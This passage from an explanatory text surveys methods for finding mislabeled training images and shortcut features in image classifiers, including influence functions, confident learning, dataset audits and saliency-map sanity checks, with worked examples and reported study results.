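Suppose a simple model looks for two things in an X-ray, a hospital tag (0 or 1) and a shadow on the lung (with a strength of 0, 1 or 2). It computes

score = 3 × tag + 1 × shadow − 2

and converts the score to a probability of disease, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The large weight on the tag is a shortcut. A sick patient's X-ray has a shadow of strength 1 but no tag, so the score is −1 and p is 0.27. The model wrongly calls the patient healthy.

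If y is 1 for images labeled "diseased" and 0 for the others, the gradient for the two weights is

(p − y) × (tag, shadow).

The test image's gradient is (0, −0.73). The table compares it with the gradients of three training images. Similarity is the cosine between the gradients, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

| Training image | Label | Tag | Shadow | p | Gradient | Similarity to test image | Self-influence | Loss |
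|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Diseased | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | (−0.12, −0.12) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| B | Healthy (wrong) | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | (0, 1.00) | −1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| C | Healthy | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | (0.73, 0) | 0 | 0.53 | 1.31 |

Image A helps most, C has no effect and B does the most harm. B shows a diseased lung that an annotator labeled "healthy", so training on it reduces the weight on the shadow.

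The self-influence column needs no test image. It measures how much training on an image reduces the loss on that same image, calculated here as the squared length of the image's gradient. Mislabeled images tend to score high because the other images contradict their labels, so the model can fit each such label only by making an exception for that image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes mislabeled images as typical examples of data that are "one of its kind".

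B has the highest self-influence, but C comes second even though its label is correct. C shows a healthy patient with a tag, and training on it reduces the model's weight on the tag. If the developer deleted every image with high self-influence, the model would rely more on the tag.

### Loss ranking and confident learning

A simpler way to look for wrong labels, shown in the last column of the table, is to sort the training images by their loss. A high loss means the model's prediction is far from the label. This takes one run of the model per image and no gradients.

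In the example, the loss depends only on the gap between p and y, while self-influence is the square of that gap multiplied by the squared length of (tag, shadow). The same is true of the last layer of a deep network with two classes, where the activations replace tag and shadow. Rankings by loss and by self-influence are therefore often similar. They differ here because B has a strong shadow, which raises its self-influence above C's. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) argues that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than loss, but that doesn't show it finds more wrong labels.

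Loss ranking can fail if training goes on too long, because the network memorizes the wrong labels and the loss on those images falls. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) uses the sequence of losses during training instead of relying on the final value, then sends the suspicious medical images for review.

Confident learning avoids the problem by splitting the data into parts and predicting the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. For each class, it sets a threshold equal to the average probability the model gives that class on images labeled with it. If images labeled "pneumonia" get an average pneumonia probability of 0.8, an image labeled "healthy" with a pneumonia probability of 0.9 is above the threshold and probably mislabeled. Each class has its own threshold because a model may be generally less confident about one class than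 another.

### How many wrong labels do they find?

Researchers usually test these methods by changing some labels at random and counting how many of them each method finds. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20% of the labels changed, *f-INE* reports that its method was only 0.05% better than TracIn on average, but 3.83% better than influence functions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that TracIn also did much better than influence functions on small photographs. The Hessian used in influence functions therefore seems to add computation without improving the detection of wrong labels.

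Jørgensen and colleagues first worked with digits, which are easier than medical images. They relabeled 20% of the nines as fours and trained a network to tell the two digits apart. They then averaged each training image's influence over all misclassified test images. At one threshold, this flagged almost 90% of the relabeled images and only 0.40% of the others.

They then changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs in the CheXpert X-rays. The changed images still tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the unchanged images. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had a changed label, compared with all ten in the example with digits. Fewer than two would be expected by chance, but this is only one X-ray. Some of the other harmful images had odd patterns or artifacts, so they may also have been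 worth checking. The researchers did not compare influence functions with loss ranking.

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares confident learning with a new method, ALED. ALED takes each image's activations just before the final layer, reduces them to a few numbers, and fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each class. It flags an image if its activations are more than twice as likely under the other class's distribution as under that of its labeled class. The table gives results for a pretrained network after the researchers changed 5% of the labels.

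| Images | Confident learning: wrong labels found | Confident learning: flags that were right | ALED: wrong labels found | ALED: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 42.3% | 94.2% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Blood cells | 28.9% | 100% | 90.7% | 96.3% |
| Retinas | 14.2% | 25.5% | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 0% | None flagged | 7.4% | 28.6% |

In 1,000 chest X-rays with 50 wrong labels, confident learning would find about 21 of the errors with one false alarm, while ALED would find about 42 with eight false alarms. Much of the difference comes from the threshold for flagging an image, since confident learning often ranked the images about as well as ALED. A developer who has time to check more images could lower confident learning's threshold to find more errors. ALED's advantage also shrank when the networks were not pretrained, and both methods did badly on breast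 ultrasound, which had only 546 training images.

Chaudhry and colleagues also tested whether removing the flagged images improves a model. With 10% of the chest X-ray labels changed, retraining without the images ALED flagged reduced test errors by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning.

Labels changed at random are easier to find than many real mistakes. If an annotator labels every faint collapsed lung "healthy", the wrong labels are consistent with one another, so the model learns the annotator's rule. Each wrong label then has a low loss and a low self-influence, and all of these methods may miss it.

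In driving images, missing labels can outnumber wrong ones. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 people label each object in several well-known datasets, then compared the results with the original labels. These datasets are for object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as classify them. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, 1,026 of the 39,597 original objects had the wrong class, and another 22,710 objects had no label. Many of the unlabeled objects were small or in areas that the original annotators had deliberately left out. Among large, clear objects, 961 had no label and 479 had the wrong class.

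Methods that had worked well on artificial errors struggled with these real ones. In an earlier study of pedestrians in KITTI, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) found that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. These methods still recovered hundreds of errors with far less work than relabeling everything.

### Should flagged images be deleted?

Chaudhry and colleagues deleted the flagged images without anyone checking them. They argue that keeping a mislabeled image often does more harm than deleting a correctly labeled one, especially in a large dataset with many similar images. But about two-thirds of the images ALED flagged in the retina dataset had correct labels, and a rare image has few similar ones to replace it. The fall in overall test errors on chest X-rays doesn't show whether the model got worse on rare cases.

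George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) say in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that wrong labels are hard to distinguish from rare but useful examples when data is scarce. In some cases the label is debatable. If 99% of patients with a certain appearance are healthy and 1% are sick, a "sick" label may look wrong even when it is correct. For a driver-monitoring camera, the few images of fully turned heads could be flagged for the same reason, even though they are the ones developers most need to keep.

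It is safer to use the ranking to decide which images an expert checks first, as Pruthi and colleagues assume a developer would. This works only if the expert can recognize the fault, and researchers have tested whether users can.

### Tracing an error to part of a training image

A ranking of training images doesn't show what in those images mattered. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (October 2025), Aziz Bacha and Thomas George add a heatmap to each influential training image. They measure the cosine similarity between the gradients of a test image and a training image, then calculate how it would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly:

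heatmap = ∂ similarity(training image, test image) / ∂ training image.

The experiment used a network that classified photographs of sheep and cows. All the training pictures of sheep had a red square in the bottom right corner, but the test pictures did not. The network learned to use the square as a sign of "sheep" and often misclassified sheep without it as cows.

A Grad-CAM heatmap of a misclassified test image mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the square, which was not in the image. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square. A developer could see from those heatmaps that the network had learned to rely on it.

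In another test, Bacha and George varied the share of dog training images with a patch from 0% to 100%, then added the same patch to test images of ships. As that share rose, the network misclassified more of these ships as dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels in the harmful training images fell inside the patch.

The heatmaps were checked by training the network for one more step on a partly hidden image. Keeping only the 20% of pixels with the highest scores lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage was no longer statistically clear when 70% of the pixels were kept.

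The errors in the sheep experiment were visible because the test images lacked the square. If the training and test images had come from a random split of one flawed collection, the test sheep would have had the square too, and there might have been few errors to trace.

Bacha and George preferred gradient similarity to influence functions because the latter often picked out unusual or mislabeled images that had little to do with the test image. This helps with finding wrong labels, but less with explaining a particular error.

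### Auditing the dataset before training

Developers can also look for possible shortcuts before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool for this from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). ICT&health reported on the tool in July 2026 in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*. G-AUDIT examines recorded attributes of each image, such as the patient's age or the year of collection, and gives each attribute two scores.

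Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is based on mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about label Y and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once attribute A is known. In the invented hospital with 500 diseased and 500 healthy patients, the uncertainty is 1 bit without the tag and 0.47 bits with it, so the tag provides 0.53 bits. If the tag were equally common in both groups, it would provide none. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for chance.

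Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. A network could infer some attributes, such as age, from signs of disease, so G-AUDIT trains separate networks on benign and malignant skin images. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if its utility and detectability scores are both high.

Drenkow and colleagues ran the audit on ISIC2019, the skin image dataset that Pahde and colleagues also used:

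| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes probably reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. The network could still predict each image's original height and width after the researchers resized all the images to the same dimensions. An audit of only age, sex and skin color would have missed the largest risks.

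To estimate how much harm such a shortcut could do, the researchers added an artificial mark that was as informative as these attributes and easy to detect. They trained a model on the marked images. When they tested it with the mark on the opposite class, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This drop is a worst case, and it doesn't show that an ordinary model trained on ISIC2019 relies on image size.

G-AUDIT can examine only attributes that someone has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a cancer clinic whose pictures often include rulers. The ISIC2019 audit had no attribute for rulers, so it could not have flagged them directly. As with clusters of heatmaps, an expert still has to judge which flagged attributes are faults.

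The records may also be wrong. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found that an image-file field meant to describe the X-ray gave the view direction in only 56.5% of cases. In 2.9% of those, it would have led a developer to label a side view as a frontal one.

Their tool, AutoQC, checks the images themselves. It standardizes brightness and contrast, removes printed text, corrects rotation, crops borders and suggests which images a radiologist should review. The researchers developed and tested it on 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centers in seven countries.

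AutoQC removed all the text from 88.5% of the test images, and another 8.9% had no text. It left some or all of the text on 2.7%. In 0.47% of images, it misidentified jewelry or metal on clothing as text and painted over part of the lungs, which could hide signs of disease.

It was much less reliable at finding poor-quality images, catching only 34.0% of them, mainly because it failed to detect scratches and missing pixels. When the researchers left out images with those faults, it caught all the rest. Processing took about 17 seconds per image on a system with 100 processors and a graphics card. At that rate, 21,862 images would take more than four days.

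Selby and colleagues also tested whether removing text changes what a model learns. They trained networks to recognize the direction of a frontal X-ray, which printed text sometimes indicates. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images. Networks trained on images without text performed well on test images with or without it. The experiment did not involve diagnosing a disease, and a diagnostic model could still recognize the hospital from something other than its printed tag.

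## Do heatmaps show what the model has learned?

Developers who use heatmaps to search for shortcuts assume that the maps depend on what the model has learned. A map can look convincing even if it doesn't. For example, an edge detector, which marks every sharp change in brightness, turns a photograph of a bird into a neat outline without using a model.

### The 2018 sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and computed new heatmaps as they went. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. If a method's heatmaps hardly change in these tests, they can't help with debugging, because they would look the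 same for a good model and a useless one.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values and so carries the image's structure into the map. The pixel rankings before and after randomization were similar if the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately if they kept them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text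 classification* (2021) also reported a correlation near zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the results of these tests depend on the images. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained and an untrained network may give the same map for good reason. They therefore joined pairs of photographs into single images, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the test. Plain gradients also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

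*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a method can get an excellent score on the randomization test by producing random noise, since the test rewards any change in the map. When only the upper layers are randomized, a good method's map should still partly resemble the original. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the map should still mark the lake as irrelevant.

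One study compared the randomization sanity checks with an occlusion test, which blurs patches of the image to see whether those with the highest relevance affect the prediction most. On the occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients and integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of their order in the sanity checks. Failing a randomization test can still be a warning sign, but passing it is weak evidence that a method is good.

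### Suppressor variables

A map that does depend on the model may still highlight something unrelated to the label. A suppressor variable is an input that has no association with the label but helps the model cancel noise in another input. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the simplest case:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d,

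where s is the signal and d is noise. Suppose x₁ is the brightness of a spot on the lung. It depends on whether there is a shadow from the disease (s) and on how strong the X-ray exposure was (d). The second input, x₂, is a spot outside the body, where only the exposure matters.

| Patient | Shadow s | Exposure d | Lung spot x₁ | Outside spot x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
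| B, diseased | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C, healthy | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D, healthy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lung spot alone can't separate the patients, because healthy patient C has a higher value than diseased patient B. The outside spot averages 2 in both groups, so it is useless by itself. Subtracting its value from the lung spot's value gives the right answer every time. The best model therefore has the weights (1, −1), and a gradient heatmap that ignores signs gives both spots equal importance.

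*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof that for linear models, the scores from gradient methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights. These methods therefore all highlight suppressors, which improve the model's predictions even though they don't predict the label on their own. A hospital tag that accompanies a disease does predict the label in the training data, but *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that heatmap methods do not distinguish such a tag from a suppressor. A developer could mistake a suppressor for a shortcut and "repair" a model that was using it sensibly.

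One remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. For the four patients, this gives 1 for the lung spot and 0 for the outside spot. The pattern-based concept vectors described earlier use the same idea. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the remedy to nonlinear models by fitting a simple linear model around one image and calculating the covariances across similar training images. On artificial images where the relevant pixels were known, their method gave less importance to irrelevant pixels than the alternatives did.

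### The 2026 watermark experiment

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heatmaps highlight the shortcuts a model relies on or anything that stands out in an image. Its motivating example was the well-known source tag on the horse pictures. LRP highlighted the tag in a model that relied on it, but might also have highlighted it in a model that ignored it.

They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset, which differed in how many pictures of each animal had a translucent watermark near the top. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third version no pictures did. For each version, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.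 The table gives the average AUROC.

| Training data | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded models' AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs, which shows that they had learned a shortcut. The balanced models did equally well on all three test sets.

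The researchers then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values called Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. They measured

relative importance = average relevance of the watermark's pixels ÷ average relevance of all pixels,

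using absolute values. A result of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice as much relevance as the average pixel. These are the results for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Confounded models | Balanced models | Models trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
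| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

On the same pictures without the watermark, the five methods scored that area between 0.99 and 1.24. All five therefore highlighted the watermark whether or not the model had learned to associate it with dogs, and they highlighted it most in models trained without it. The edge filter, which uses only the image, gave similar numbers.

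Clark and colleagues used R² to measure the share of the variation in relative importance that each factor explained. Across all the models, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether a model was trained on the confounded or the balanced data explained only 2% or 3%.

They also repeated the experiment with the color scale reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, the watermark received less relevance than the same area did without it. The same happened with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced models.

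A further experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Models trained on this version had an AUROC of 0.97 on images confounded in the same way but only 0.64 when lightness was unrelated to the class. Every method except deconvolution gave lightness more relevance in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of how the researchers had trained the model. Deconvolution came closer to the ideal, giving lightness extra relevance in altered images only if the model had learned lightness as a shortcut.

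Clark and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps mainly reflect how much something stands out in the test image, and that the methods' earlier successes need to be reexamined. But the original horse finding doesn't rest on heatmaps alone, because pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made the model classify it as a horse.

### How far does the conclusion hold?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a reply to Clark and colleagues, so counterarguments have to come from the details of their experiment and from other studies.

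One weakness is that averaging absolute values can give a high relevance to a watermark that, as a whole, had no effect on the class score. For example, if its four pixels have relevances of +3, −3, +2 and −2, they cancel out, but the average of their absolute values is 2.5. Hinns and Martens average the signed values before taking the absolute value, which would give 0 here. In their experiment with horses and zebras, the watermark's rank rose as a larger share of the zebra training images contained it. The test images were the same each time, so this is hard to explain if relevance depends only on what stands out in an image.

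The figure of 3% also understates the effect of the shortcut. Clark and colleagues calculated it from images with and without the watermark together, so the large difference between those images accounts for most of the variation. With the alpha-beta rule, adding the watermark to a cat picture raised the relevance of the watermark's area about 40% more in the confounded models than in the balanced ones (1.10 versus 0.79). With integrated gradients, the gain was about 13% larger. The methods did respond to the shortcut, but a developer with only one model couldn't have told a gain of 1.10 from one of 0.79.

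The results from models trained without watermarks are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they seem. The unfamiliar watermark disturbed these models' predictions, lowering their AUROC from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded test images, and a correct heatmap should show that effect. The researchers could have checked whether the heatmaps were wrong by measuring how much the watermark changed each prediction, but they did not.

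The heatmaps also depend on the methods' default settings. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP compared each image with a baseline of zeros, which is black on the normal color scale and white on the reversed one. A bright watermark is far from black but close to white, so its relevance should fall when the scale is reversed. A developer could choose a better baseline, such as the same picture without the watermark, but only if they already suspected the watermark. Clark and colleagues deliberately used the default settings because tuning a method requires knowing the right answer in advance.

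Relative importance also compares the watermark only with the average pixel. The cat's face may have scored much higher than the watermark, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They tested small networks with three convolutional layers and did not test Grad-CAM.

More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what a heatmap should show. Clark and colleagues want it to highlight only inputs that are statistically associated with the label. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. A biologist looking for the causes of a disease wants to know what predicts it, while someone checking a credit model may want to know which inputs the model uses.

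For safety, what the model uses is usually more important. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example buys a scanner that leaves the area outside the body black, so the outside spot is always 0. Healthy patient C now gets a score of 3 − 0 = 3, and the model reports a disease. The engineers needed to know that the model depended on the outside spot, even though it was not a shortcut.

Requiring each input to be associated with the label can also rule out real evidence. If a class depends on whether two marks have the same color, neither mark's color may predict the class alone, even though the two colors together determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that some information exists only in combinations of inputs.

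Comparing models is more reliable than looking at one heatmap. Achara and colleagues compare the suspect model with one trained on balanced data, which largely cancels out anything both models highlight only because it stands out. The correlation they report rose with the strength of the shortcut, as did the relevance of the patch in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. But a developer can't train the balanced model without knowing which feature to balance.

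### A marker that Grad-CAM found in its absence

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) includes a small demonstration with the kind of control that Clark and colleagues asked for. It uses two networks, each trained on 300 images per class to distinguish cats from cars. For one network, every training picture of a car had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. That network classified 98% of test images correctly when they all had the square, but only 63% when none did. The other network, trained without the square, scored 83.5% with it and 86.5% without it.

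The table shows how often the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the square's place.

| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without the square | 56% | 92% |

A white square in a corner stands out at least as much as a translucent watermark, but neither method's heatmap peaked there unless the network had learned to rely on the square. The last row is the most surprising, because the corner was empty. A network that has learned that a square means "car" can treat an empty corner as evidence for "cat". In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, by contrast, the area where the watermark would have been got about average relevance in pictures without one.

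This teaching example uses one network of each kind and a perfect shortcut, whereas the watermark appeared on only 80% of the dogs. It also records only the highest point of each map. Still, it shows that Clark and colleagues' result may not apply to every method or shortcut.

### Do heatmaps locate disease?

Medical researchers often test a heatmap by checking whether it highlights the place where a radiologist sees the disease. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at another American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings, the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the correct area in 57.5% of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists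 who marked a single point for the same findings placed it inside the correct area in 88.8% of cases.

The results varied greatly by disease. For the convolutional network, the heatmap's peak was in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining of the lung) in Hanoi.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, explains why a high localization score may not mean much. The heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a box in a fixed position can locate every enlarged heart without any model. Qiu turned heatmaps into boxes and compared them with control boxes of the same size placed elsewhere, such as at the center of the image. Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM beat the best control box for only two to four of seven findings on one dataset and two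 of eight on another. Three radiologists beat the best control box for four to seven findings.

A heatmap in the wrong place can mean that the method failed or that the model really was using something else. If a model uses the chest drain to detect a collapsed lung, an accurate heatmap will highlight the drain and fail the test. A heatmap can also match the radiologists' boxes well but the classifier's behavior poorly. Qiu combined a heatmap with a map of how unusual each part of the X-ray looked, made by a network that had never seen disease labels. The combined map overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes, but it matched the classifier's behavior worst when Qiu covered parts of the image to see which ones affected the classifier.

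Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether heatmaps can warn users about individual mistakes, which matters more in a hospital. For each disease the model reported, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest. They then calculated the probability that a correct report had a more concentrated map than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance:

| Network and site | Heatmap concentration | Model's own confidence |
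|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, training hospital | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The warning system was based on confidence, meaning how far the model's score was above the threshold for reporting the disease. Adding the heatmap measure did not noticeably improve the system at any site, and in Hanoi it made the warnings for the convolutional network worse. After accounting for confidence, more concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so the system adjusted for the heatmaps in the wrong direction there.

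These Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomization test, so they depended on what the networks had learned, but they did not reveal which answers were wrong. The measure is crude because a chest drain is also inside the chest, and a model that relied on the drain could have a highly concentrated map. The study tests heatmaps only as warnings of wrong answers for single patients, and does not test whether they help find patterns across thousands of images.

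### Adding and removing the suspected feature

Once developers suspect a particular feature, they can test it without a heatmap. They add it to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and measure how the prediction changes. For the hospital tag, they might take 200 X-rays of healthy patients without a tag and run the model on three versions of each. The numbers here are invented:

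| Version | Average probability of disease | Images called "diseased" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 8 of 200 |
| Plain gray patch in the corner | 0.12 | 12 of 200 |
| Hospital tag in the corner | 0.65 | 132 of 200 |

The gray patch controls for the effect of covering the corner. It accounts for 0.02 of the increase, so the tag itself adds 0.53. The developers should also remove the tag from X-rays of diseased patients. If the average probability falls sharply, the model was relying on the tag for some of its correct answers too.

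The direction of the change in predictions matters as well as its size. The models that Clark and colleagues trained without watermarks became less accurate when watermarks appeared, even though they could not have learned watermarks as a shortcut. An unfamiliar feature can shift predictions in either direction, whereas a shortcut shifts them toward the class it accompanied in training. Developers should therefore report the change for each class separately, since a single accuracy figure can't show the direction.

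Developers can also use this kind of test to tell a suppressor from a shortcut, provided they change the image the way it would change in reality. In the two-spot example, a stronger exposure raises both values. If patient A's exposure goes from 3 to 5, the values become 6 and 5 and the score is still 1, so exposure is not a shortcut. Blacking out only the outside spot would change the score from 1 to 4, which could make the spot look like a shortcut. Occlusion tests that cover one patch at a time have this problem, so they can favor heatmaps that highlight suppressors.

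In a related test called remove-and-retrain, researchers delete the pixels with the highest relevance from the training images, train a new classifier on what is left and measure how far its accuracy falls (*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability*, 2020). A large fall shows that the deleted pixels contained information about the label, but not necessarily that the original classifier used them. Accuracy can also stay high even if the heatmap was right about the original classifier, because the new one may learn to use features that the original ignored.

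Editing works well for tags, rulers and watermarks. A chest drain is harder to edit because it crosses the lung, and an imperfect edit may leave traces that the model reacts to. Developers can instead compare real X-rays with and without a drain among patients with the same diagnosis, as Kina and Petersen did. However, those patients may differ in other ways, such as how ill they are. A feature like the patient's sex affects the whole image, so there may be nothing specific to add or remove.

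## Can developers notice a flaw they were not looking for?

Developers can paste a tag onto an X-ray to test whether a model relies on it, but only if they have already thought of the tag. Flaws that nobody suspects are harder to notice. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice such flaws. They compared the explanations of faulty and sound models, then asked 200 people to judge a model.

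### Models with a planted flaw

The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they tied one class to an artificial feature, which was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In one version, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

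To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images that lacked the feature and that the model had assigned to some other class. They then added the feature:

spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the tied class.

A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features.

They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity called SSIM, where 1 means identical. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They defined three measures:

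- **Known-signal detection** compares the faulty model's heatmap of an image containing the feature with an ideal map that highlights only the feature. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty and sound models' heatmaps of images without the feature. A high score is bad, because the faulty model's map would look normal.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' heatmaps of images with the feature. A high score is bad, because the sound model would look faulty too.

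These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Feature and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
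| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps located the tag fairly well but not the blur, so they would have been little help even to a developer who suspected blur. They also tended to highlight the tag even when the model ignored it. On tagged images, the sound models' heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to an ideal map of the tag alone, not far below the faulty models' scores. Clark and colleagues found the same problem with watermarks.

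Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown flaw, but the cause-for-concern scores support this less strongly than they seem to. For three of the four methods, the scores for the tag were between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. The faulty model's maps therefore looked rather different from the sound model's, even without a tag in the image. But the similarity between two sound models is missing, and if that is also about 0.37, the difference has nothing to do with the flaw. Even if the flaw does cause the difference, a developer with one model has no sound model to compare it with.

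The measure also assumes that the developer looks only at images without the feature. In the invented hospital, where 90% of the diseased X-rays had a tag, anyone who looked at a few heatmaps of diseased patients would see tags in most of them, though they might not pay attention to the tags.

The researchers also tested TCAV and influence functions. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when they tested those concepts directly. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores of faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top for a faulty model, but only if the test image also had a tag.

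### What 200 people made of a faulty model

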